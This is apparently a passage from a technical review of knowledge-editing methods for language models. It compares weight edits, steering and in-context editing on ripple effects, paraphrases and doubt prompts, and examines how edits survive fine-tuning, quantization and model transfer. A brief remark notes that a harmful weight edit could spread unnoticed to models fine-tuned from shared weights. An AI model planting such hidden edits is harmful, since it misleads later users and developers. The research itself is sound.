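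When an edit failed to reach a consequence, the model usually gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or wrote something like "unknown", rather than repeating its old answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures for each of several combinations of method and model, and the old answer accounted for at most 32% of them. LLaMA declined to answer in 71% of the failures with in-context editing and 45% of those with ROME.

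These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the newest models in the study date from 2022 and early 2023. ROME's results also improved steadily with model size in the study, which is a reason to expect different scores from larger models.

### Paraphrases and doubt in 2026

*The Anatomy of an Edit* compares weight editing, in-context editing and steering on the same 120 CounterFact edits, made one at a time. Each cell below shows the GPT-2 XL result first and the LLaMA2-7B result second.

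| Method | Edited question | Paraphrases | Unrelated answers kept | First doubt prompt | Second doubt prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% / 100% | 80% / 81% | 86% / 91% | 36% / 3% | 7% / 41% |
| MEMIT | 81% / 100% | 45% / 83% | 99% / 94% | 25% / 12% | 3% / 54% |
| IKE | 99% / 100% | 70% / 89% | 17% / 34% | 6% / 0% | 1% / 5% |
| SAKE | 99% / 98% | 85% / 83% | 83% / 84% | 99% / 92% | 99% / 96% |
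| MEGA | 99% / 99% | 93% / 91% | 87% / 89% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% |

The doubt prompts test whether the model keeps the new answer after an objection. For the Eiffel Tower, the first prompt would contain the question, the answer "Rome", an objection that this can't be right, and a request to reconsider. The second would contain an assertion that the tower is in Paris, a reply that agrees and apologizes, and then the question again. The edit passes if the model still answers "Rome".

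MEGA reached the most paraphrases in both models. SAKE, the other steering method, did no better than MEMIT on LLaMA2-7B. Both weight editors also left more unrelated answers unchanged on that model than either steering method did.

Most of the steering methods' overall lead comes from the doubt prompts. For LLaMA2-7B, the paper's average over all five columns is 0.95 for MEGA and 0.69 for MEMIT. Over the first three columns alone, the averages are 0.93 for MEGA and 0.92 for MEMIT.

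The first doubt prompt is a weak test of whether an edit holds, because the prompt contains the new answer and even a weak edit may be enough to make the model repeat it. In one of the paper's tests on GPT-2 XL, steering the attention outputs in layers 0 to 25 made the model give the new answer to 16% of the plain questions, but to 100% of the questions with this doubt prompt. The second prompt is harder, and the same edit passed it 47% of the time. Neither prompt can show that a model treats the new fact as true, since a model could repeat the answer without using the fact in any other task.

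*The Anatomy of an Edit* reports MEGA's results for the layers that worked best and doesn't mention using a separate set of edits to choose them. The other editors ran with default settings. This probably inflates MEGA's advantage slightly, but it can't explain gaps as large as those on the doubt prompts.

### Questions that need a second step

The paper also uses 120 edits from Popular, the subset of RippleEdits about well-known people and things. Again, the first figure is for GPT-2 XL and the second for LLaMA2-7B.

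| Method | Edited question | Comp. I | Comp. II | Alias | Subject's other facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96% / 99% | 22% / 20% | 0% / 4% | 53% / 73% | 27% / 53% | 0.40 / 0.50 |
| MEMIT | 55% / 98% | 24% / 18% | 0% / 3% | 22% / 79% | 38% / 41% | 0.28 / 0.48 |
| IKE | 96% / 93% | 9% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 5% | 39% / 86% | 0.29 / 0.38 |
| SAKE | 45% / 47% | 60% / 13% | 35% / 24% | 70% / 63% | 38% / 48% | 0.50 / 0.39 |
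| MEGA | 80% / 82% | 28% / 7% | 45% / 25% | 64% / 64% | 32% / 33% | 0.50 / 0.42 |

The two steering methods tie for first place on GPT-2 XL, but on LLaMA2-7B ROME beats MEGA, 0.50 to 0.42. MEGA still does much better on compositionality II (25% against 4%), while ROME leads on every other measure. No method comes close to answering most two-step questions on the larger model.

A difference in mechanism would explain why steering does better on compositionality II. ROME's edit depends on the key at the subject's last token, and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name "Prince". Thibodeau met the same problem when he asked an edited model about the Eiffel Tower without naming it. A steering method only needs its scope detector to classify the prompt as in scope. It then steers the output towards the new sibling, who is the right answer in compositionality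 II. In compositionality I, the question asks for the sibling's profession, so steering towards the sibling's name doesn't help.

The averages deserve little weight, however. In one test on GPT-2 XL, steering the feed-forward outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer to 2 of the 120 edited questions. It still scored 100% on aliases and averaged 0.42, higher than ROME's 0.40, probably because the alias test counts only successful edits, as Cohen and colleagues' tests did. If so, SAKE's 70% on aliases covers fewer than half of its edits, while ROME's 53% covers nearly all of them.

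Some of the scores also seem to be based on only a few questions. Every compositionality II score for GPT-2 XL is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test of about 20 questions. SAKE would then have answered 7 correctly and MEGA 9.

The scope detector may have limited MEGA too. With the Popular edits, MEGA's success on the edited question never rose above 81.7% on either model, whichever layers it used. Success would be capped in this way if the detector rejected the remaining prompts.

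### One prompt against a hundred

ROME needs one prompt for each edit. SAKE and MEGA fit their maps to about 100 paraphrases, and for the Popular edits they also use prompts that state the consequences. These prompts are close to the test questions, so SAKE and MEGA have to generalize less than ROME does.

Scialanga and colleagues ran several simpler methods that let us separate the effect of this data from the effect of steering. One is activation addition, which they built from a single pair of prompts per edit and combined with SAKE's scope detector. Another, "uniform steering", averages over all of SAKE's prompts but adds the same vector every time. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B on paraphrases from 2,000 CounterFact edits, compositional questions from 885 Popular edits and the first doubt prompt from 150 CounterFact edits.

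| Method | Data per edit | Paraphrases | Comp. I | Comp. II | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One prompt | 74% / 68% | 39% / 28% | 17% / 8% | 33% / 1% |
| Activation addition | One pair of prompts | 30% / 34% | 27% / 10% | 29% / 18% | 82% / 83% |
| Uniform steering | SAKE's prompts | 35% / 41% | 48% / 21% | 32% / 21% | not reported |
| SAKE | Paraphrases and, for Popular, consequences | 85% / 82% | 50% / 44% | 33% / 28% | 99% / 92% |

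The first two rows give the fairest comparison because both methods use minimal data. Activation addition resists doubt far better than ROME and does better on compositionality II, but it does much worse on paraphrases and compositionality I. Steering itself therefore seems to help when the right output is the new object and the difficulty lies in the surrounding prompt. This makes sense because the edit pushes the output towards one answer whatever else the prompt contains.

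SAKE leads on paraphrases because of its data and its map together. Averaging over many prompts raises a constant vector's score by only 6 or 7 points, and the vector still reaches about half as many paraphrases as ROME. Replacing the vector with a map that depends on the hidden state adds another 49 points on GPT-2 XL and 41 on LLaMA2-7B, but the map can't be estimated without the prompts. Scialanga and colleagues found that about 50 paraphrases were enough for a score of 84% on 150 edits.

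How well an edit reaches its consequences seems to depend heavily on how many example prompts about them the method is given. On LLaMA2-7B, Scialanga and colleagues gave SAKE around 50 such prompts per edit, and it scored 44% on compositionality I. The later comparison in *The Anatomy of an Edit* used 10, each with four slightly altered copies of its hidden state, and SAKE scored 13%. On GPT-2 XL, both papers used 10 prompts, and SAKE scored 50% in the first paper and 60% in the second. The papers also differed in their edits and some settings, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the score fell sharply only on the model for which the later paper used fewer prompts.

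### Giving a weight editor more facts

If data explains much of SAKE's success, a weight editor given the same data should improve. Scialanga and colleagues tested this with CompMEMIT, a version of MEMIT that writes the edited fact and 10 of its consequences at once. It scored 21% on compositionality I and 0% on compositionality II with GPT-2 XL, and 17% and 8% with LLaMA2-7B. On aliases it scored 10% and 8%, compared with 52% and 48% for ROME. CompMEMIT did better than ROME at preserving the subject's other facts on LLaMA2-7B, keeping 49% compared with 30%, although the paper concludes that it was worse on every measure.

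CompMEMIT is an unequal test of the data, because it received no paraphrases. MEMIT's formula also suggests why adding consequences may have done harm. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" share nearly the same key at "Tower", yet MEMIT computes a separate value for each. Suppose that the two prompts have exactly the same key $k$, of length 1, that the missing differences are $r_1$ for "Rome" and $r_2$ for "Italy", and that $C_0$ is the identity matrix. MEMIT then shifts the output for that key by

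$$\Delta W k = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{3}$$

Both questions get the same mixture, a third of $r_1$ plus a third of $r_2$. Writing "Rome" alone would have given the city question half of $r_1$. With 11 facts on one key, each would contribute a twelfth of its own difference. Whatever the differences have in common still adds up, but whatever separates "Rome" from "Italy" is diluted.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces JNO, a newer weight editor designed to plan around this conflict. For each edit, JNO first assembles a neighbourhood of related facts. Logical rules and a language model supply the facts that should change, such as the first lady when an edit changes the US president. The neighbourhood also includes facts about the same subject that should stay the same, such as the country's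 capital and currency.

JNO then chooses values for all the changing facts together. Let $k_i$ be the key of fact $i$, $o_i^*$ its new answer and $v_i$ the value the editor plans to write. JNO minimizes

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 + \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The first term makes each fact produce its new answer. The second keeps the changes small, and $d_i$ makes it stricter for facts whose keys resemble those of protected facts. The third pulls two facts' values together when their keys are close, because $s_{ij}$ is then large. For the Eiffel Tower, this favors a value that can support both "Rome" and "Italy", whereas MEMIT would mix two separately computed values. If the planned values fail to produce the new answers, JNO skips the edit. Otherwise, it writes the values into the weights with AlphaEdit's method.

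Huang and colleagues gave the competing methods the same neighbourhood facts. They made 839 Popular edits in succession, in batches of 10, and counted skipped edits in every score. The results below are for Llama 3 (8B). The columns label RE as two-step questions and FF as preservation, which appear to be what the paper means by those abbreviations.

| Method | Edited question | Logical gen. | Two-step | Alias | Subject's other facts | Preservation |
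|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 37.3% | 58.2% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 62.6% | 55.7% | 41.4% |
| SAKE | 99.1% | 62.5% | 49.3% | 66.4% | 58.7% | 49.7% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 63.8% |

JNO beat SAKE on all five measures besides the one for the edited question, on Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Part of the margin comes from skipping 3.7% of the edits. Without skipping, JNO's lead on Llama 3 shrank to between 1 and 8 points. Removing the third term of the objective lowered each of the three measures of propagation by 11 points, which supports the idea that conflicting values were part of the problem.

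The team that developed JNO ran all of these tests. In them, SAKE answered 99% of the edited questions correctly on Llama 3, compared with 47% on LLaMA2-7B in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. The models and the data differ, but such a large gap suggests that the implementation matters as well. JNO's rules and the benchmark's questions both derive from Wikidata, an online database of facts, so some neighbourhood facts may also be test questions. That would help every method that received those facts.

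Even so, the results weaken the case that activation edits are inherently better at propagating consequences. With the same related facts on Llama 3, ROME scored below SAKE on every measure, but JNO, a weight editor that accounts for conflicts between those facts, scored above SAKE on everything except the edited question itself. Steering's remaining distinct advantages are its resistance to doubt prompts, which Huang and colleagues don't report for JNO, and probably part of its lead on questions that describe the subject without naming it.

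Both SAKE and JNO need a person or program to list the consequences beforehand. Huang and colleagues point out that no finite list can guarantee that an edit gets the unlisted consequences right, since two edits may agree on every listed fact and still disagree on an unlisted one. Scialanga and colleagues say that one type of consequence, reverse relations, doesn't fit easily into their method.

### Why the "Imagine that" prompt did so well

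The RippleEdits results suggested that a model that reads a new fact in its prompt could work out the consequences as questions arise, without needing a list of them. IKE's scores on the Popular edits seem to contradict this. With IKE, LLaMA2-7B correctly answered 6% of the questions on compositionality I and none on compositionality II.

The two studies used different prompts. Cohen and colleagues stated the new fact in one sentence, while the later study used IKE, whose retain demonstrations (examples where the answer should stay the same) may have made LLaMA2-7B keep its old answers too often. The model kept 86% of the subject's other facts but gave the new answer for only 5% of aliases. If it compares names, it would treat an alias as a different subject. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by running both prompts on the same Popular edits with LLaMA2-7B.

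The choice of model also matters. Cohen and colleagues left GPT-2 XL and GPT-J out of their in-context results because at most 20% of the edits were testable on them. In *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the "Imagine that" prompt scored 26.1% on the Popular edits with GPT-J, and ROME scored 48.4%. With Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA trained on conversations, the prompt scored 82.0% and ROME 68.7%. The weak results for GPT-2 XL in the later study are therefore unsurprising. But LLaMA2-7B is newer than the LLaMA model that did well in 2023, so its failure must have more to do with the demonstrations or the scoring than with the model.

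Cohen and colleagues scored the methods generously. They tested consequences only when the model had accepted the edit and had known the original answers, so the questions differed somewhat between methods. They counted a response as correct if any name for the right answer appeared within 20 tokens. Their averages also included aliases, on which every method scored at least 86.8%.

In-context editing does poorly on doubt prompts, which RippleEdits doesn't include, with or without demonstrations. When Scialanga and colleagues put "Imagine that" and the new fact before such prompts, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B gave the new answer at most 4% of the time. Zheng and colleagues' results suggested that older models tend to copy an answer from the prompt. In the second doubt prompt, the old answer appears after the new fact, so a model that copied it would give the old answer again.

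### Reasoning from a supplied fact

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the new fact alone isn't enough for a model to identify which chain of facts a question involves. Their method, RippleCoT, adds five worked examples, each with a new fact, a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. In an example about the Eiffel Tower, the reasoning would be "The tower is in Rome. Rome is in Italy." and the answer would be "Italy".

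It was tested mainly on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that need two to four steps. The figures below are for MQuAKE's counterfactual edits and the Popular edits from RippleEdits.

| Prompt | MQuAKE, GPT-J | MQuAKE, Vicuna-7B | Popular, GPT-J | Popular, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine that" and the new fact | 67.2% | 20.6% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| With "Think step by step" | 59.3% | 20.0% | 30.2% | 43.2% |
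| RippleCoT | 81.7% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 89.8% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples mostly made these small models perform worse, while the worked examples helped in every case. With GPT-J on the Popular edits, though, RippleCoT only matched ROME (48.4%).

The gains on MQuAKE probably overstate what the method would do elsewhere. By default, the worked examples came from MQuAKE. When GPT-J wrote the examples without seeing any from the benchmark, its score fell to 69.5%, just above its score with the plain "Imagine that" prompt. Some prompts also contained every fact needed for the answer. One gave a man's citizenship as Indian and India's capital as Taloga, followed by a question about the capital of his country. The model had to connect the two facts but didn't need to recall either. Zhao and colleagues also counted an edit as successful if the model correctly answered any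 one of three versions of the question.

Larger models gained less from the examples. GPT-4o scored 79.1% when only asked to think step by step and 87.9% with RippleCoT, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.8% and 85.2%. Many newer models reason before they answer without being asked, so the benefit of worked examples may have shrunk further. Stating a single corrected fact and letting a capable model reason may therefore be enough to reach many of the fact's consequences. However, a user who disputes the fact in the same conversation could still lead the model to abandon it.

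## How long does each kind of edit last?

An edit lasts as long as the prompt, database, code or model file that holds it. Weight edits are in the model file, so they survive more events than edits held elsewhere, but further training can still make them stop working. In published tests, fine-tuning on unrelated material removed anywhere from almost none to most of the edited facts.

### Four events

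Suppose an operator's model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The table shows whether it would still do so after each of four events.

| Edit | What it depends on | New conversation | Restart of the service | Copy of the weights given to someone else | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact typed by a user | The text of that conversation | No | Only in the saved conversation | No | The text stays, but the model may use it differently |
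| Fact in a system prompt or retrieval store | The operator's prompt or database | Yes | Yes, if the operator saved it | No | As above |
| Steering vector, or SAKE's map and scope detector | Inference code and its saved files | Yes | Yes, if the software reloads them | No | The files stay, but may no longer fit the model's hidden states |
| ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit | The model file | Yes | Yes, if the operator saved the edited file | Yes | Often fades |
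| Steering folded into the weights | The model file | Yes | Yes, if the operator saved the edited file | Yes | The weight change stays, but its effect may not |

The two kinds of edit differ most when someone else receives the weights, because only a weight edit goes with them. The recipient may not know about the edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that a harmful edit could spread this way to every model later fine-tuned from those weights.

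A temporary activation edit in one model can also lead to a lasting change in another model that trains on its output. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), after student models trained on text from a steered model, their hidden states shifted in a direction similar to the steering vector. The experiments concern traits rather than facts.

### What fine-tuning does to edited facts

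Two studies edited facts in a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model on something else. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts the model had learned in pretraining. Wen and Zhang first removed any training text that shared a content word with the facts, so that the training data would neither contradict the edits nor reinforce the pretrained facts.

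After Llama 3 (8B) was trained on question-and-answer examples, it still gave the new answer for 37% of the facts edited with ROME, 63% of those edited by fine-tuning a single layer, and 82% of those edited with MALMEN, which, like MEND, uses a second network to compute the weight change. In all three cases, the model kept 82% to 83% of the facts learned in pretraining.

MALMEN's edits were less durable than pretrained facts, even though the two had similar scores after the later training. That training lowered the score for edited facts from 100% to about 82%. It barely changed the score for pretrained facts, which editing had already lowered from 100% to about 80%.

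The kind of training also matters. Wen and Zhang trained GPT-2 XL on web text, film-review classification, question answering, and short factual statements from CounterFact. ROME and MEMIT edits were the least durable on the first three, but ROME's were the most durable on CounterFact, where the training data had the same format as the edits.

Cheng and colleagues tested many more edits at a time, up to 10,000, then fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions. The table gives the success rate on zsRE, where the model has to produce the new answer. The first figure in each cell is for 100 edits and the second for 10,000.

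| Model | Method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 80.0% / 62.6% | 58.4% / 20.3% | 81.2% / 63.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 97.2% / 62.3% | 67.8% / 25.8% | 18.0% / 22.1% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% / 96.6% | 88.8% / 66.5% | 98.0% / 89.4% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% / 89.8% | 84.7% / 50.0% | 98.5% / 74.6% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | MEMIT | 86.0% / 48.6% | 76.3% / 48.6% | 22.7% / 14.0% |
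| Llama 2 (7B) | AlphaEdit | 93.3% / 84.3% | 58.0% / 46.0% | 21.8% / 24.4% |

Full fine-tuning damaged the edits much more than LoRA did in Llama 2, but less in GPT-J. On Llama 3.1 (8B), the newest model in the study, the success rate of 1,000 MEND edits fell from 82% to 63% after training with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Training on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, usually did more damage than training on the commonsense questions, by up to 14 points.

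The overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure. The paper reports the same four success rates for MEMIT on Llama 2 with 1,000 zsRE edits as with 1,000 CounterFact edits. The two datasets are scored differently, so at least one set of rates is probably a copying error. Some of the apparent loss may also be a change in how the model answers, because most of the commonsense questions were multiple-choice.

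### Why edited facts fade faster

Wen and Zhang suggest two reasons. A fact appears many times in the pretraining data, in different wordings, while an edit often relies on a single wording. Pretraining also seems to spread a fact over many layers, whereas ROME writes it into one.

An edit can be lost even if the model initially gives the new answer a high probability. Right after ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the new answers had an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the pretrained facts, yet the pretrained facts lasted longer.

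Judging by ROME's formula, training could weaken an edit without changing the edited matrix. The edit adds its full shift for only one key. If training changes earlier layers, "Eiffel Tower" may produce a slightly different key and receive only part of the shift. If training changes later layers, they may no longer turn the edited value into "Rome".

Cheng and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Fine-tuning moved the hidden states much further than editing had, and in a nearly unrelated direction. Edits that survived had moved the hidden states further than edits that didn't survive.

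When an edit fades, the old fact doesn't necessarily return. In one of Wen and Zhang's examples, GPT-2 XL originally named Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and ROME changed the answer to Apple. The model then trained on web text:

| Stage | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Before editing | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20% |
| After ROME | Apple 99% |
| After 0.4 passes through the data | Apple 30%, Intel 18% |
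| After 2 passes | Intel 25%, Nokia 15% |

After fine-tuning, Apple dropped out of the model's top three answers, but the original answer, Microsoft, didn't come back. The model usually gave another answer of the same type instead. Cheng and colleagues also saw this when an edit changed the model's answer for where an engraver worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to restore the original answer, even if it removes an edit.

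### AlphaEdit and large numbers of edits

AlphaEdit's edits usually decayed more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's score by 35 points and MEMIT's by 10. The clearest exception is GPT-2 XL with 10,000 edits, where LoRA fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's score by 42 points and AlphaEdit's by 37.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that AlphaEdit's edits can be lost in training because AlphaEdit writes them into directions that ordinary text barely uses, which is also how it protects other facts. These directions hardly affect the model's predictions on the training data, so training can overwrite them with little penalty.

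This explanation is incomplete. In the simplest form of gradient descent, a training step changes a matrix only along directions that its inputs use and leaves unused directions unchanged. LoRA and common optimizers don't have this restriction, so they could disturb AlphaEdit's edits in the way Cheng and colleagues describe.

The two-dimensional example suggests another possible cause. There, AlphaEdit had to protect the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, so it could use only the direction $(0.6, -0.8)$ to edit the key $(1, 0)$. Suppose that training moves the edited key to $(0.96, 0.28)$. The plain rank-one edit would still supply 96% of the shift, but AlphaEdit's would supply only

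$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.6 - 0.28 \times 0.8}{0.6} \approx 59\%$$

If the key moved the other way, AlphaEdit's shift would be too large. An edit confined to a few directions depends on a small part of the key, so a small change in the key can have a larger effect on it. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how far the keys moved, so this is a conjecture.

Edits also tend to fade more when there are more of them. In GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's score by 10 points with 100 edits, 15 with 1,000 and 30 with 10,000. Llama 2 didn't follow this pattern: the score fell by 10 points with 100 edits but didn't fall with 10,000. However, over half of those 10,000 edits had failed from the start, and the ones that worked may have been unusually robust.

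### Freezing the edited layers

If training damages an edit by changing the layer that holds it, freezing that layer should help. Wen and Zhang tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, by editing layer 1 and then fine-tuning only the layers above a chosen point. The higher that point was, the more edits survived. When they trained only the layers above 40, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones.

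In further tests that trained windows of five layers, edits to layer 10 lasted least well when the window was centred on that layer. But freezing layers means the model needs more training to learn the same material, and many edits could eventually leave no layers free to train.

Cheng and colleagues seem to contradict this. After 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, the new answer was more probable than the old one 96% of the time. That share fell to 66% when they then trained only the edited layers, and to 72% when they trained only the others. Training every layer supposedly left it at 98%, which would mean that freezing the edited layers made the edits less likely to survive.

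The 98% is doubtful because it matches the paper's main result for GPT-2 XL, as does the corresponding figure for 1,000 edits. The main result for Llama 2 is 61% with 100 edits and 57% with 1,000. Freezing the edited layers kept 72% and 60%, so it helped compared with those results. The benefit is still much smaller than in Wen and Zhang's experiment, perhaps because AlphaEdit spreads its change over several layers and the model held many edits at once.

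### Failed edits that begin to work

Fine-tuning occasionally made a failed edit succeed. In one example, Cheng and colleagues tried to change a model's answer about the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model produced "United States", but after fine-tuning on unrelated questions it produced "English".

They attribute this to conflicts within a batch. One edit may make "English" more probable while another, meant to produce "Russian", makes it less probable. If fine-tuning erases the second edit, the first can start to work. They don't test this by removing the conflicting edit alone. Fine-tuning may also have made common answers more likely, since they found that edits whose answers were common words tended to survive or emerge.

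### Steering folded into the weights

Glass and colleagues tested whether steering lasts longer when it is built into the weights. In one experiment, they found a direction associated with brief answers and strengthened it in the matrices that write to the residual stream. They then gave the models 300 prompts that invited a long explanation but ended with a request for a very brief summary.

Each steered model went through either supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to reproduce example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored its answers. Both methods changed all the weights. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

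| Model | Unsteered | Steered | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| SOLAR (10.7B) | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Reinforcement learning preserved the effect in every model. The training itself did not cause the short answers, since unsteered models averaged 95.9 tokens after the same training. With supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models stayed as brief as before or became briefer, but SOLAR lost the effect entirely and Qwen lost most of it. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves the effect better.

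Glass and colleagues then measured how much of the original weight change the training had reversed. If $E$ is the change made by steering and $U$ the later change made by training, the reversed fraction is

$$-\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}$$

where $\langle U, E\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A value of 1 would mean that training had taken back the whole edit. The highest value in any run was 0.79%, and the average was 0.09%. The paper's other experiment, on refusals, likewise found that behaviour could return while the weight change stayed in place.

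Later training can cancel an edit's effect on an output without reversing the edit's change to the weights. Suppose an edit changes two weights by $(3, 0)$ and training then changes them by $(0, 4)$. The reversed fraction is zero because training didn't change the first weight. But for the input $(4, -3)$, the edit adds 12 to the output and training subtracts 12, which returns the output to its original value.

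A weight change can therefore outlast its effect on behaviour. Comparing two model files can show that an edit is still there, but checking whether it still works requires testing the model. Glass and colleagues did not identify what compensated for the steering, and they tested a style and a safety behaviour rather than a fact.

### Moving an edit to a new model version

Glass and colleagues recommend steering at inference time where possible, because the operator can recompute the vector after each round of training. Reusing the old vector is less reliable. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improved mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models. In three groups of Qwen and Llama models, vectors from the instruction-tuned version gave the base model 28% to 38% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. An operator who updates a model usually needs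 the opposite transfer, from an older version to a further-trained one. A factual edit may also tolerate less error than a general skill.

An operator can also convert a steering vector from one model for use in another. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) does this by learning a map between the hidden states of a small model and a larger one from the same family. Fitting the map requires access to both models and enough examples.

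Weight changes can also move between versions. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, adds the difference to a newer base model, and reports that this can work for whole rounds of fine-tuning. A ROME edit is more likely to break when moved this way because it depends on the exact key that the old model computed for "Eiffel Tower", but repeating the edit on the new version takes only one prompt.

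A fact stated in the prompt is the easiest to move to a new model version because it doesn't depend on a particular model's hidden states. The operator still has to check that the new version uses the fact properly.

### Quantization

Operators often quantize a model before they deploy it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. With $b$ bits and weights that span a range $R$, the gap between neighbouring values is

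$$q = \frac{R}{2^b - 1}$$

If weights from 0 to 3 are quantized to evenly spaced values, the gap between neighboring values is 0.2 with 4 bits and about 0.012 with 8 bits. An edit that raises a weight from 0.42 to 0.47 disappears with 4 bits, because both numbers round to 0.4, but survives with 8 bits. Lakra and Feng (2026) argue in *CACHE-UK* that quantization cancels any edit whose changes are all smaller than the gap.

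Rounding makes a small weight edit noisier, but not necessarily weaker. If an edit adds 0.05 to each weight and the weights are then rounded to the nearest 0.2, a weight that rises from 0.48 to 0.53 will round to 0.6 instead of 0.4, which is four times the intended change. If the weights are evenly spread, a quarter of them change by 0.2 in this way and the rest stay the same, so the average change is still 0.05.

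Quantization can still undo small weight changes. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantizing a model can bring back knowledge it had been trained to forget. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that forgetting methods make small changes throughout the model to protect other knowledge, and that 4-bit rounding often masks these changes. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that larger changes in a few layers survive better, which may be an advantage for methods like ROME. The effect was small at 8 bits in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), where quantizing an edited model from 16 to 8 bits lowered its score on a forgetting benchmark from 0.770 to 0.762.

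*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested factual edits by editing 50 zsRE facts at a time in Llama 3 (8B) and quantizing the model either before or after editing. Edits deteriorated most between 4 and 2 bits, and the quantization method GPTQ damaged them more than AWQ, another method, did.

Editing a model before quantizing it worked better with GPTQ, while quantizing first worked better with AWQ. At 4 bits with GPTQ, the order changed the success rate by 36 points for fine-tuning edits, 37 for LoRA edits, and only 3 for MEMIT edits.

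An operator can avoid some of the rounding problem by storing edits separately from the model. *LadderEdit* (2026) stored 2,000 edits to Llama 3 (8B) as separate LoRA matrices. Reducing those matrices to 8 bits lowered the average score only from 0.94 to 0.93, because the gap between representable values depended on the range of the edits rather than the range of the model's weights.

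## What else does each kind of edit change?

A weight edit changes numbers that the model uses for every input, so it can damage any answer. An activation edit can damage answers only while code outside the model applies it. This favours activation edits when both kinds do equal damage, but the amount of damage varies widely with the method, the number of edits and the strength of the intervention.

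### Hundreds of edits in one model

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported the effects of making up to 1,000 CounterFact edits, one after another, in GPT-J or GPT-2 XL. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits, gave worse answers about neighbouring subjects and did worse on four language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit, which the paper calls a disabling edit, ruined the model. The model lost almost all the earlier edits and failed the language tasks, and new edits no longer worked. Disabling edits left the edited matrix about 400 times as far from its original values as normal edits did.

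Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the sudden collapse to a fault in ROME's code. ROME's formula uses one key throughout, the average $k$ over prompts with random snippets in front. The code used this average in some places and the key from the plain prompt, $k^o$, in others:

$$\Delta W_{code} = \frac{(v - Wk^o)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k^o}$$

In the correct formula, the denominator $k^T C^{-1} k$ is always positive. The faulty code uses two different keys, so its denominator can come close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the two-dimensional example, where $W$ and $C$ are the identity matrix, the correct update shifts the output for $k = (1, 0)$ by $(-1, 2)$. If the plain prompt's key were $(0.1, 0.995)$, the faulty code would shift the same output by about $(-1, 10)$.

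The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. After 5,000 consecutive edits in GPT-J, the new object was more probable than the old one for 97.9% of edited prompts, compared with 62.4% for the original code. Using the plain prompt's key everywhere also prevented the collapse, so the mismatch between the keys, rather than either key itself, caused it.

The corrected version of ROME still did damage. For neighbouring subjects, the correct object was more probable than the new one in 59.5% of cases after the 5,000 edits, compared with 80.6% when Gupta and colleagues made the same edits one at a time. Performance on other tasks also declined. But older comparisons in which the model collapses after a few dozen ROME edits probably reflect the faulty code as well as the method.

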